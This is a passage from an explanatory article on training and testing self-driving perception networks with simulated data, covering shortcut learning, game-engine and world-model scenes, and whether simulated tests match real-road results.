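Other tests also show that camera position matters. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) rendered identical scenes with 14 camera arrangements and found substantial changes in performance. It also introduced a measure of how much two arrangements differ in the position, angle, field of view and number of their cameras. This measure reliably ranked how difficult each transfer would be, and a carmaker could calculate it before recording anything with the new car. *BEVHeight++*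 (2023) applied random tilts to the camera and claims an improvement of around 577% over existing detectors, which is possible only if those detectors scored below 15%.

### Expected places and companions

Networks can also use an object's surroundings as a shortcut. Cars are usually on roads, pedestrians are often near kerbs, and a ball rolling into the street makes a child more likely to follow. This context is useful when the object is distant, dim or half hidden.

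Suppose a dim shape's appearance is 50 times as likely if the shape is a pedestrian as if it is anything else. Near a crossing, where one such place in ten contains a pedestrian, the probability that the shape is a person is about 85%. In the middle of a freeway, where the figure might be one in 100,000, that probability falls to 0.05%. Both probabilities are right on average, but a car that treats 0.05% as zero will hit the rare person who has walked away from a broken-down vehicle.

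A sharper image should outweigh the surroundings. If a pedestrian were a million times as likely as a non-pedestrian to look like the shape in the image, the probability that the shape on the freeway is a pedestrian would rise to 91%. But a network may not learn this balance. If all the pedestrians in its training data are near kerbs, it has no examples from which to learn how much weight to give appearance when a pedestrian is somewhere unusual. *One-Pixel Shortcut* cites earlier work in which networks classified the same object differently in different environments.

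Objects that often appear together can also mislead a network. In most recordings, a person next to a bicycle is riding it or has just got off, so a network trained on them learns little about someone pushing a bicycle across the road, as the woman in the Tempe crash was.

An overturned lorry lacks several familiar cues at once. An approaching car's camera captures a roof or an underside instead of a rear with lights and a number plate. The wheels may be off the ground, the dark gap beneath the body is missing, and the lorry lies still across lanes where traffic normally moves. A network might detect a lorry with any one of these changes but miss one with all of them. Training on more upright lorries would do little to help, and might strengthen the network's association between lorries and wheels on the road.

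### What other sensors and varied training can fix

Lidar removes the main geometric problem because it measures distance directly. A lorry's roof reflects laser pulses whether or not a network recognises it, and the car can brake for a solid surface in its path without classifying it. This works only if the developers have built in a check for solid surfaces, instead of passing the planner only the objects that the network can classify.

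Lidar networks have their own shortcuts, such as the typical length of a German car, and can also depend on how the sensors are arranged. *From One to the Power of Many* (2024) tries to reduce this dependence on sensor arrangement by removing a random wedge of points from each training scan, or by adding a slightly shifted and rotated copy to imitate several sensors.

Radar measures distance and speed without needing a horizon or a shadow. But bridges, signs and drain covers also return strong echoes, and software that ignores stationary echoes to avoid phantom braking may ignore a stationary lorry as well.

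Two cameras that view the same object can measure its distance from the difference between their images. With cameras 30 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 30 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between the two images. A one-pixel error changes the estimate to 27 or 33 metres. At 60 metres, the same error changes it to 50 or 75 metres, so the method is less accurate at long range, where early warning matters most. The views of cameras facing different directions around a car may also overlap very little, leaving many objects visible to only one camera.

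Video gives a network views from different moments. In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested 33 networks in altered conditions and found that using a longer history of video made them considerably more robust.

Developers can also vary the cue in training so that it no longer predicts the answer. *Towards Domain Generalization for Multi-view 3D Object Detection in Bird-Eye-View* (2023) altered the apparent angle of the nuScenes cameras during training. Turning them sideways always helped on Waymo's data, where the cameras point in different directions. Tilting them up and down helped more on Lyft's, probably because those cameras are at a different height. Kuang and colleagues go further by rendering training images from randomly placed cameras and giving the network the distance to the road at each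 pixel. They report significant gains across nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft for three types of network.

Variation in training can make a network perform worse under normal conditions. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* found that randomly dropping cameras in training made a network more robust when one failed. But when the calibration was nearly perfect, networks trained without calibration noise did best, because they could rely on the exact camera positions. A developer who compares networks only by their score on the usual car would therefore choose one that handles calibration errors worse.

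Camera angles are fairly easy to vary because engineers know that they differ and can change them in software. Context is harder to vary because developers first have to notice what is missing from the training data, such as overturned lorries.

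## How game-engine data are made and what errors they teach

A simulator can supply the images of overturned lorries that real datasets lack. Once someone has built a 3D model of a lorry, software can lay it on its side across any lane, in any light, and produce thousands of labelled images. CARLA, the simulator used in several of the camera tests above, does this with Unreal, a video-game engine. But a person or a rule places everything in a simulated world, and a network trained on the images can learn any choice that is made the same way every time.

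### The making of one image

To render a cyclist on a town street, a simulator first needs a *road map*, a 3D model of the streets with their lanes, kerbs and buildings. Building one takes skilled work, so a simulator usually has only a few. For *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025), Marcus, Vogel and colleagues took about 15,000 frames from nine CARLA towns, or nearly 1,700 per town, so the same buildings and junctions appeared repeatedly. They also note that simulations usually don't model changes in ground height realistically. If every road is level, the distance formula from the previous section always works, and training puts little pressure on a network to learn another cue.

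The software then fills the street with 3D models from an *object library*. If the library has only one bus model, every bus in the training data has the same shape, whatever its colour. The quality of the models matters too. *CARLA2Real* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2025) reports that CARLA has relied mainly on free or lower-quality models, and that the trees in its older towns are crude, angular shapes.

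*Placement rules* determine where the objects go. *Meta-Sim* (Kar, Prakash and colleagues, 2019) describes a common kind, the scene grammar. It lays out the centre line of a road, adds parallel lanes and lines up cars along each lane. It draws the cars' spacing and angle from probability distributions that an engineer has chosen. These rules can produce any number of different streets, but a lorry never lies across two lanes unless someone writes a rule for it.

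A *traffic model* moves the vehicles. CARLA's vehicles behave quite uniformly by default, so Marcus and colleagues let them exceed the speed limit by up to 30 km/h, follow one another at distances of 20 centimetres to 3 metres, and make U-turns in the middle of the road. Some vehicles collided and caused traffic jams, which made recording less efficient but added variety.

Next, a *sensor model* sets the position of the camera or lidar and how it turns the scene into readings. If the camera always has the same height and angle, the network may learn to depend on them. Simple sensor models also leave out the faults of real sensors. For example, a basic lidar model returns a clean point for every pulse that hits a surface, but a real lidar gets nothing back from some surfaces.

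The *renderer* calculates the colour of each pixel in a camera image from the shapes, materials and lights in the scene. *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception Models in Simulation* (Acuna, Philion and Fidler, 2021) points out that renderers can't simulate all materials and weather equally well, and that snow is notoriously difficult. Snow is also scarce in recorded datasets.

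The last step is *automatic labelling*, which takes almost no human effort because the software already records what each object is and where it stands. *Driving in the Matrix* (Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues, 2016) describes how the researchers obtained labels from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The game kept a loose 3D box for each nearby object, along with the class and distance of every pixel. The researchers' software traced the outline of the pixels marked as vehicles, used the distances to separate cars that overlapped in the picture, and drew a tight box around each vehicle.

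A simulator can produce bad labels even when it has complete information about the scene. For example, it can draw a box around a car that is completely hidden behind a van. If that box stays in the training data, the network is penalized heavily for missing a car that no sensor could detect, and it can reduce the loss only by guessing from the surroundings. Some visible cars also have no box. CARLA doesn't label the parked cars built into its town maps because it doesn't register them as vehicles. Marcus and colleagues had to identify these cars separately so that training wouldn't treat them as background.

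### Grand Theft Auto as a training set

Johnson-Roberson and colleagues asked whether free labels from a game could replace human ones. They trained the same type of car detector on 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 game images, and on 2,975 real images from Cityscapes, a dataset recorded in German cities. They tested all four detectors on 7,481 images from KITTI, none of which they had used in training. A detection matched a labeled car if their boxes had an intersection over union of at least 0.7. KITTI's "hard" level includes small cars and cars that are mostly hidden.

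| Training images | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from the game | 55.4% | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| 50,000 from the game | 68.6% | 50.1% | 39.3% |
| 200,000 from the game | 68.0% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| 2,975 real (Cityscapes) | 62.5% | 42.7% | 35.7% |

In a 2016 study by Johnson-Roberson and colleagues, training on 50,000 or more game images gave better results at every level than training on fewer than 3,000 real ones. This mattered because labelled driving data were scarce at the time. But 10,000 game images gave worse results than the real set, and increasing the number from 50,000 to 200,000 helped little. The researchers concluded that a game image is less useful for training than a real one because real scenes vary more in light, colour and texture.

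The comparison was not quite even. The researchers derived the Cityscapes boxes from rough outlines, which put the real data at a disadvantage when the test required accurate boxes. But Cityscapes and KITTI both come from Germany and contain similar cars and roads, which should have helped the real data. The detectors are long out of date, and they had to find only cars, for which developers have plenty of real examples.

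### The appearance gap and the content gap

Simulated data can differ from real data in two ways. The *appearance gap* is the difference in colour, texture, light and sensor noise, as when simulated cars look like plastic. The *content gap* is the difference in what objects occur and in their frequency, shape and position, as when a photorealistic street has no delivery vans. Kar and colleagues give the example of Virtual KITTI, a simulated dataset whose makers matched the positions of objects to recordings from Karlsruhe. However realistic its images, it would be a poor match for Tokyo, which has much heavier traffic and many more high-rise buildings.

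Kar and colleagues tested how much scene content matters by changing it while keeping the same renderer. They started with scenes generated from hand-written rules. They then trained a network to adjust the cars, then the camera, and then the buildings, trees and pedestrians, until the rendered images statistically resembled KITTI's. Last, they also rewarded the network when a car detector trained on its scenes did well on 100 labelled KITTI images.

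They handled appearance separately with *image translation*, in which another network repaints simulated images to look real. The table gives average precision for cars on KITTI at an intersection-over-union threshold of 0.5.

| Training data | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.7% | 63.7% | 62.2% |
| Adjusted content | 66.7% | 66.3% | 66.2% |
| Hand-written rules, translated images | 71.1% | 75.5% | 65.3% |
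| Adjusted content, translated images | 77.5% | 75.1% | 68.2% |
| 100 real images only | 61.2% | 62.0% | 60.7% |
| Hand-written rules, then 100 real images | 71.3% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Adjusted content, then 100 real images | 72.4% | 73.9% | 73.9% |

Adjusting the content improved the results by about three to four percentage points. If appearance were the whole problem, translation should have removed this advantage. It remained at the easy and hard levels, but at the moderate level the hand-written rules did slightly better. Kar and colleagues consider the content gap confirmed. Content does seem to play a part, but translation alone helped more than adjusted content alone at two of the three levels. After further training on 100 real images, the advantage from adjusted content shrank to about one point.

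The method also can't add anything that the original rules leave out. Kar and colleagues found that the detector lost some precision with both simulated datasets, probably because their scenes had no buses or trucks, so it couldn't learn that these are not cars. Scenes can also match the look of real images without making sense. When a scene was too crowded, the network sometimes moved one car exactly inside another, so only one was visible.

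### Which parts of the simulator matter

Acuna and colleagues studied more parts of the simulator. They trained networks on 28,000 simulated moments from CARLA, with the cameras placed as in nuScenes, and tested them on real nuScenes data. Each network predicted an overhead map of the ground that vehicles cover, scored by the intersection over union of the predicted and true areas.

The usual placement rule puts vehicles on the roads of the CARLA town. An alternative ignores the roads and scatters vehicles around the recording car, most densely in a strip ahead and behind, thinning out to none at 50 metres to either side. Although this can put cars where no real car would be, it raised the score slightly, from 9.8% to 10.3%. When image translation was also used, the score rose from 13.3% to 14.3%.

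Combining scattered cars with *domain adaptation* gave the best score, but the overlap was still low at 17.8%. Domain adaptation adds unlabelled real images to the training and pushes the network to represent simulated and real scenes in the same way. Acuna and colleagues also used the network's own confident answers on real images as labels.

Acuna and colleagues use a theorem to argue that adaptation can fail if objects are in the wrong places. For example, suppose a vehicle covers a patch of ground in 50% of simulated scenes but only 10% of real ones. If the two kinds of scene become indistinguishable inside the network, it will predict a vehicle there equally often in both, so its error rates on simulated and real scenes must add up to at least 40%.

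Some features of the simulator mattered much less than a developer might expect. Switching the traffic model on or off had no effect. The camera network worked from a single moment and could not use motion, so traffic models might still help networks trained on video. Vehicle colours also made little difference. Scattered cars in permanent sunshine gave better results than cars kept on roads in any mixture of weather, even though nuScenes includes rain and night scenes.

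The number of different vehicle models did matter, although adaptation made up for much of the loss when there were very few. The adapted network still missed an orange bus in a garage, and Acuna and colleagues think adaptation is unlikely to help with vehicles that look very different from CARLA's. The network also placed one car behind the camera much closer than it was, and it occasionally reported pedestrians as vehicles. Acuna and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a link between legs and bicycles. If this guess is right, the link is a shortcut of the kind described in the previous section. Developers could test it by adding more pedestrians to the simulated scenes and checking whether the mistake becomes rarer.

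### Label conventions and lidar

Marcus and colleagues trained a lidar detector on several versions of their CARLA data and tested it on both simulated and real scenes. They found that details of the labels and the sensor made a large difference, even though lidar should be easier to simulate than a camera because it measures shapes, which are recorded exactly in a simulator. The table gives average precision for cars at the moderate difficulty level, where a match requires an overlap of at least 0.7.

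| Training data | Tested on CARLA | Tested on KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, original boxes | 93.2% | 37.3% |
| CARLA, smaller boxes | 89.5% | 62.8% |
| The same, with solid windows | 86.9% | 54.0% |
| Smaller boxes, more realistic two-part lidar | 89.6% | 64.3% |
| The same, with simulated reflection strength | 89.9% | 55.5% |
| KITTI | – | 82.9% |

Adjusting the labels brought the largest improvement. A simulator draws its box around the whole car, whereas a human annotator who can see only one end may draw a shorter one. Marcus and colleagues therefore shortened each box by 0.2 metres plus a quarter of the length without lidar points. The box for a 4.5-metre car with points along only 2.5 metres of its length would become 0.7 metres shorter. They made smaller changes to width and height.

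When the researchers scored only the flat boxes in the camera image, precision was about 81% with either set of labels, so the detector had been finding the cars. Most of the failure was therefore a disagreement about size, as with the German and American cars in the earlier cross-dataset tests. Smaller boxes correct for both annotators' habits and real differences in car size, so Marcus and colleagues can't tell how much each contributed. Smaller boxes also aren't necessarily better for driving, despite the higher score, because a planner needs the car's full length.

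CARLA's sensor model gets car windows wrong. By default, its lidar treats a moving vehicle as a simple solid shape, so the pulses stop at the glass. Real pulses often pass through the glass and leave holes in the car's outline. Training on cars with solid windows lowered the score on the KITTI benchmark by nearly nine points.

Real lidar also measures how strongly each pulse returns, which helps to pick out reflective surfaces such as number plates. Adding a simulated version of this signal slightly improved the results in simulation but lowered them by almost nine points on KITTI. The researchers infer that the network learned a pattern in the simulated signal that real data lack. The version with the highest score on CARLA had the lowest on KITTI, so choosing by simulated score would have selected the version that performed worst on real data.

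### What variation and realism can fix

Simulation has advantages despite these errors. Developers can change one feature and keep everything else the same, as researchers did to isolate the effect of camera height, described in the previous section. They can make a rare scene as easily as a common one, and they can re-record the same scene when a new car has its sensors in different places. Collecting labelled data can also be quick. Marcus and colleagues collected roughly 1,000 labelled frames an hour.

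*Domain randomisation* uses this control to vary textures, lighting, backgrounds and object poses far more than realism requires. The aim is enough variety that the real world looks like one more variation. It can also stop a network from relying on shortcuts, such as using shadows to find cars. Marcus and colleagues used a mild form when they randomly tilted the simulated lidar. The cars in their data had appeared too close to the centre, and afterwards their positions were much more like those in KITTI.

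In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) review research on the difference between synthetic and real data and report that adding variation often helps more than improving visual realism. Their review comes from two defence research institutes and covers object detection in general, so the balance may be different for driving. But the finding fits Acuna and colleagues' result with cars scattered off the roads.

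Randomisation can reduce both gaps, but only for features that someone has thought to vary. Acuna and colleagues add that careless randomisation can increase the difference in where objects occur. Hofmeijer and colleagues doubt that the gap can close completely, because some real variation is unpredictable.

Image translation addresses only the appearance gap, and a content gap can cause it to introduce errors. In the usual method, one network repaints simulated images while a second tries to tell them from real ones. If the real streets have more trees than the simulated ones, the second network can use the missing trees as a clue, and the first may respond by painting trees into the sky. The simulator still labels that area "sky", so a model trained on the translated image is taught to label trees as sky. Pasios and Nikolaidis blame such errors for the very small benefits that several earlier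 studies found.

Their own tool reduces the errors by giving the translation network extra information from the game engine, such as the distance and material of each surface, and by comparing matching patches of simulated and real images rather than whole scenes. It can translate about 13 images a second on a powerful graphics card. But the result still depends on the real images used as the target. Cityscapes was recorded by day in good weather, so translating images to match it won't teach a network what a German street looks like in a snowstorm.

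### Simulated objects in real streets

Another approach adds simulated 3D objects to recordings of real driving. *Augmented Reality based Simulated Data (ARSim) with multi-view consistency* (Anwar, Choe and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system from the chip maker NVIDIA. The system estimates the lighting from the car's camera images, finds a free place for the object, and renders it with a shadow from the viewpoint of every camera. It then updates the labels, including those of any real objects that the new one hides.

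The real background has no appearance gap, and the added objects reduce the content gap. Because those objects are simulated, a network could in principle learn to spot traces of the editing. Anwar and colleagues tested their networks on real scenes, where this shortcut would not help.

The benefit depended on what the network had to detect. Adding 186,000 simulated people to 2.2 million real ones raised average precision from 80.7% to 81.8%. Simulated cyclists and motorcyclists outnumbered real ones, but average precision for them rose only from 82.8% to 84.2%. Anwar and colleagues point out that these scores were already high and that real people vary widely.

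Results improved more for rarer objects. For hazards such as boxes, tyres and shopping trolleys within 10 metres of the car, the average error in the distance to the nearest obstacle fell from 1.28 to 1.01 metres. Recall rose from 41.8% to 47.1%, while precision fell slightly. The largest change was for parking locks, small barriers used in some countries to block a parking space. The real training data contained about 25,000 of them. Adding 131,000 simulated locks nearly doubled the score for detecting whether a space had one, even though the simulated locks came from only six 3D models.

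Anwar and colleagues also compared fully simulated scenes with simulated objects added to real streets. The targets were the dummies that Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, uses in its tests. Without any real training data, average precision for pedestrian dummies was 10% with fully simulated scenes and 52% with simulated dummies in real streets. Anwar and colleagues considered even the better result inadequate for use without real data. A network trained on these dummies may also learn what they look like and earn a better safety rating without getting better at detecting people.

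### Mixing simulated and real data

Adding real data is the most reliable remedy in these studies, and it can reduce both gaps. Jaipuria and colleagues replaced some of their real training images with synthetic ones and kept the total the same, so extra images could not explain any improvement. The table compares real data alone with the best mixture of each kind.

| Task and test data | Real only | With simulated images | With translated images |
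|---|---|---|---|
| Parking slots, car park in Palo Alto | 0% | 11.6% | 32.4% |
| Lanes, trained on CULane and tested on TuSimple | 49.8% | 66.9% | 69.7% |
| Depth error on unseen KITTI routes (lower is better) | 6.7 m | 5.0 m | 5.0 m |

The simulated images varied the features that the real ones lacked, such as shadows, worn lane markings and different times of day. Mixing the two reduced performance on the original test data only slightly, with the parking score, for example, falling from 91.4% to 90.2%. The improvements in the table are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best mixture using the same test data they reported results on.

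More variety did not always help. When Jaipuria and colleagues mixed KITTI with images from cameras with a different focal length, training for depth estimation failed completely. Of the training sets they compared, synthetic images alone gave the worst depth results.

A small amount of real data can make a large difference. When Marcus and colleagues gave their CARLA-trained detectors further training on about 400 KITTI frames, precision rose to between 80% and 82%, close to the 82.9% of a detector trained on the full KITTI set. The original boxes then did as well as the smaller ones. It is hard to say how much the simulation contributed, because they did not test a detector trained on those 400 frames alone. Kar and colleagues did make such a comparison with 100 real images, and training on simulated data first added about ten points or more. When Marcus and colleagues used all the KITTI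 data for the further training, starting with simulated data improved the result by less than half a point.

Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that a little real data may correct shortcuts that a network has learned from flaws in the simulation, but they regard the cause as an open question. If they are right, ordinary real data may not correct these errors in the rare scenes that developers most want to simulate. Four hundred ordinary frames contain plenty of cars, so they can correct what a network has learned about car windows, but they can't do the same for overturned lorries if they show none. The best evidence for mixing real and simulated data therefore comes from common objects, and developers still need some real examples of a rare object to check that the network learned the right thing from the simulated version.

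None of these experiments shows what data trained the networks in cars on the road. NVIDIA and Ford researchers have published results on tasks that matter to carmakers. Anwar and colleagues used an in-house NVIDIA network and in-house recordings, but they do not say whether NVIDIA has used the added objects to train a released system, or what share of its training data those objects make up.

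## Reconstructed and generated scenes, and when simulated tests can be trusted

A hand-built world contains only the models and rules that someone put into it. Two newer methods start from recordings instead. *Neural reconstruction* fits a 3D scene to one recorded drive, so software can render it from new positions. A *learned world model* is a network, trained on large amounts of video, that generates new sensor data from a text prompt, a road layout or a driving action. Developers use both to produce training data and to test finished systems. Testing is more demanding, because a flawed scene can hide a fault or make a working system look faulty.

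### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Reconstruction software needs the recorded images, the exact position of each camera and usually a box around every moving object. It starts with a rough scene, renders it from a recorded camera position, compares the result with the real image, and adjusts the scene to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the rendered views closely match the recorded ones. A *neural radiance field*, or NeRF, stores the scene in a network that gives the colour and density of any point in space. *Gaussian splatting* stores the scene as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs, which a computer can draw faster. Developers can then shift the car into another lane or move a pedestrian, and render what the sensors would have recorded.

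The recording has no information about surfaces that the cameras never captured. If the car passed only one side of a parked van, a view from the other side may contain smears and holes. Waymo notes that splatting breaks down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one. The fitted colours also include the sunshine and shadows of the original drive, so a car moved into the shade can stay brightly lit. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, also criticise mismatched lighting between inserted objects and their background.

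*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) used NeuRAD, then a leading method. NeuRAD treats every moving object as rigid, which works for cars but not for a walking person's legs. The study excluded scenes at night and in heavy rain because no neural rendering method for driving could reproduce lens flare or water spray. The method therefore could not be used in the dark, where Li and colleagues' pedestrian detectors missed the most people.

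### Generating scenes with a world model

A driving world model usually receives a few frames of video and generates frames that might follow. It is trained to continue recorded video, but to generate a longer scene it has to continue from its own output, which *HelloWorld* (2026) points out is different from the recordings it learned from. Small errors can build up, so a van may gradually change shape, or a cyclist may pass behind a bus and not reappear.

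A game engine produces camera and lidar data from the same 3D objects, but a world model may generate them without a shared 3D scene. A pedestrian could then appear in the image without any lidar points, and a perception system might fail because of a conflict that real sensors would not produce. Labels are also less reliable, because developers often use the requested layout as the label, and the model may draw a bush where they asked for a pedestrian.

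The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, is adapted from Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. It generates both camera and lidar data. Engineers can control it through the car's actions, the layout of the scene or written instructions, and it can turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record. Waymo demonstrates it with scenes of an elephant, a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, but the announcement contains no measurement of whether these simulations improved perception. Waymo acknowledges that longer simulations are harder to keep stable.

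The British company Wayve has a similar line of models. Its *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that generates video for several cameras at once, controlled by the car's motion, other road users, the environment and the road layout. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion adjustable numbers, twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on ten times as much data. James (2025), in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports the company's claim that early studies found simulated results close to those on the road, but gives no figures. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate such models, so whether their results can be trusted is evidently still an open question.

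NVIDIA presents its OmniDreams model mainly as a way to test driving software. The software drives through a generated scene, and its actions change what the model generates next. Such tests could reveal planning mistakes, but they do not by themselves show that a detector trained on the generated scenes would find more pedestrians.

Independent comparisons give reason for caution. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found that no world model was good at everything. Models that produced convincing textures often violated physics, and those that kept shapes stable made things behave less realistically.

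### Measured gains in perception

Zeng and colleagues, from Peking University, the carmaker Xiaomi and elsewhere, found a flaw in earlier evidence that generated images help detectors. Researchers had typically trained one detector on generated data and then on real data, and compared it with another trained only on the real data. The first detector had twice as much training, so any improvement might have come from the extra training rather than the generated scenes.

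Zeng and colleagues gave a detector twice the usual training on real nuScenes data alone, and its average precision was 38.4%. Detectors that also used data from five earlier generators scored between 35.4% and 38.1%. A detector trained with the team's own method, Dream4Drive, which added only 420 edited samples to 28,130 real ones, scored 38.7%. Its 0.3-point difference from the detector trained on real data alone is small enough that another training run might reverse it.

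Dream4Drive inserts 3D objects into real videos and uses a world model to blend them in, with shadows and reflections. At a higher image resolution, the researchers compared it with simply pasting in the same objects:

| Amount of training | Real data only | Objects pasted in | Objects blended in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.1% | 40.1% | 40.7% |
| Double | 42.2% | 42.9% | 43.6% |
| Triple | 43.1% | 43.1% | 44.5% |

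With the standard amount of training, plain pasting accounts for 4.0 of the 4.6 points gained. Generation seems to matter more when training is longer. After three times the standard amount, the pasted objects no longer helped, but the blended ones still added 1.4 points.

These results are weak evidence about rare scenes. Most of the gain came from buses, trucks and construction vehicles, and the 3D objects were based on nuScenes images, so the detector mainly got more views of things already in the recordings. Inserting objects on the left of the car helped slightly more than inserting them on the right. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because most vehicles in the dataset are on the left. If so, added data scored better when it matched an imbalance in the original recordings.

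Lindström and colleagues found a small gain from training on new viewpoints. They rotated the cameras in reconstructed scenes so that the car appeared to cross its lane at unusual angles, then added these images to the training data for a network that maps lanes and road edges. On real images from places absent from the training data, the network's average precision rose from 26.6% to 27.5%. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) also reports better detection on real scans after training with simulated ones, and notes that few studies of splatting test this.

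Body shape may matter for simulated pedestrians. *BodyBridge* (2026) compares methods of making simulated people look real and finds that detectors tended to improve more on real KITTI images when the method preserved the person's pose. The results are averages over six training runs, but other visual qualities may have varied along with the pose, so the paper does not claim that preserving the pose caused the improvement.

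*World Engine* (2026) reports that training on generated dangerous encounters improves driving policies, which choose the car's path. This does not show that the training improves perception, because a car can get better at avoiding a vehicle that cuts in without getting better at detecting it.

### Whether generated scenes fill gaps in coverage

Engineers can only prompt a model for scenes they have already thought of, such as an elephant on the road. Prompts therefore help with rare scenes that are known but hard to record, and do much less for the missing mass. Engineers could instead let the model generate scenes at random and look for surprises, but what they find would depend on what the model learned and how often it produces each kind of scene.

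Still, a generator can add information that the fleet's own data lacks. Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own driving is limited by that company's experience, whereas Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos. This is plausible, since many people have filmed elephants. *HelloWorld* makes the same distinction and adds that general video lacks the geometric and semantic controls that a driving simulator needs. Waymo also transfers what the model learned from 2D video into lidar output, but if no Waymo car has ever scanned an elephant, engineers have no real scan to check the generated one against.

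An experiment could separate the value of wider video from the value of rearranging the fleet's own data. Researchers would choose a scene class with plenty of real examples, such as horses on the road, and remove every horse from the driving data. They would then train two generators of the same design, one on the remaining driving data alone and the other on wider video and then the same driving data. Both would use the same component for interpreting text, so that it could not explain a difference between them.

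Each generator would produce 5,000 scenes from the same prompts for horses. The researchers would train one copy of a detector with each set and a third copy with 5,000 generated scenes of ordinary traffic, then test all three on the real horses they had set aside. Suppose the detector trained with ordinary traffic finds 30% of the horses, the one trained with the fleet-only generator's scenes finds 35%, and the one trained with the widely trained generator's scenes finds 70%. The prompts and the fleet's data would then account for a gain of 5 percentage points, and the wider video for another 35.

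That would still not measure the contribution of the person who thought of horses. To measure it, the researchers could run the second generator without prompts and count how often a horse appears. If one appears once in ten million scenes, the model can generate horses, but developers who had not thought of them would be unlikely to find out. The researchers would also have to make sure that the wider video did not contain the test recordings.

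### The same scene on the road and in simulation

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways simulation can mislead. It creates *false confidence* if a system passes in simulation but fails on the road, and *false alarms* if a system fails only in simulation. The most direct check is to run the same perception system on a real scene and its simulated copy, and compare what it detects in each.

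A system can have the same recall in real and simulated tests while missing different road users in each. Suppose a test contains 100 road users, and the system finds 95 in the real recordings and 95 in the simulated copies, so recall is 95% in both. The five it misses in the real recordings are walking in front of a low sun, and the simulator does not reproduce the glare. The five it misses in simulation are cyclists whose legs the reconstruction has blurred.

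| | Found in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Found on the road | 90 | 5 |
| Missed on the road | 5 | 0 |

The simulation reproduced none of the real failures, and all five failures it produced were false alarms. An engineer who relied on it would work on cyclist detection and leave the glare problem unfixed.

Counting how often the two results agree does not solve this. They agree on 90 of the 100 road users, but two results with 95% recall and unrelated errors would agree about 90.5% of the time. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) uses this kind of measure for a system that monitors the inside of a car, with a doll in place of a baby, and reports 89% agreement between real and simulated scenes. That would be good evidence that the simulated tests can be trusted if the system is often wrong, but almost none if it is right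 95% of the time.

A more useful number is the share of real misses that the simulation also produces. Estimating it requires many real misses. Even if the simulation had reproduced all five in the example, the true share could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence.

Lindström and colleagues ran a large paired test of three camera detectors. They kept some nuScenes images out of the reconstruction, rendered the same views, and ran each detector on both versions. To measure agreement, they treated the detections on the real images as the correct answers for the rendered ones, then did the reverse and averaged the two scores. The score also reflects errors in position, size and speed, so it is stricter than counting matching objects. The last two columns show the results after extra training on real images altered to look like NeRF renderings.

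| Detector | Average precision, real images | Average precision, rendered images | Agreement | Precision on real images after extra training | Agreement after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2% | 13.5% | 46.3% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| PETR | 38.6% | 20.2% | 55.4% | 31.4% | 67.9% |
| BEVFormer | 38.4% | 29.1% | 76.6% | 37.5% | 80.7% |

PETR and BEVFormer did almost equally well on real images but reacted very differently to the renderings. A simulator can therefore be fairly trustworthy for one network and misleading for another, and developers should repeat the paired test when they retrain the network. The extra training raised agreement for all three networks but lowered PETR's precision on real images by about seven points, so aiming only for agreement could produce a worse detector.

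Agreement also fell as the virtual car moved away from its recorded path. For BEVFormer after the extra training, it was 77.4% on the original path, 68.3% one metre to the side and 59.5% at two metres. Part of this drop may come from the comparison method. No real images exist from the shifted positions, so the researchers compared the new detections with the original ones after adjusting their coordinates, but a sideways move can hide an object that was visible before. Paired tests are therefore most reliable close to the recorded drive, although developers mostly want simulation for situations that differ from it.

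Visual likeness is easier to measure but is a rough guide. Lindström and colleagues found that LPIPS and FID, two common measures of how similar images look to people, correlated clearly with detector agreement. But *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) stresses that such measures do not show whether a perception model responds to two images in the same way, so it tests generated frames with detectors trained on real ones. For simulated rain, *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) recommends both kinds of check. It advises engineers to compare the size, speed and distribution of the drops with those of real rain, rather than trust the device's setting alone, and then to test whether detection gets worse in the same way.

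A network can make the same detection on the road and in simulation for different reasons. If it finds a car by its shape on the road but by its shadow in simulation, the results will match until the simulated weather is cloudy. *C-DFF* (2026) compares which parts of a scene, such as the road or other vehicles, most influence a network's output in KITTI images and their virtual copies. It found differences in these influences that could help engineers correct a simulator. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) takes a similar approach with three fixed networks, which estimate the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines.

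Paired tests are fairly common in research. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 105 concerned perception and 132 made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. Only 61 combined different kinds of measurement, such as sensor data and driving behaviour, so most could not trace a flaw in an image to its effect on the car.

### What simulated miles count

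Waymo says that its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds. Such a total can be much larger than any road record, but its meaning depends on the scenes that the simulator produced. The failure rate per simulated mile is

failure rate = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + q₃f₃ + …

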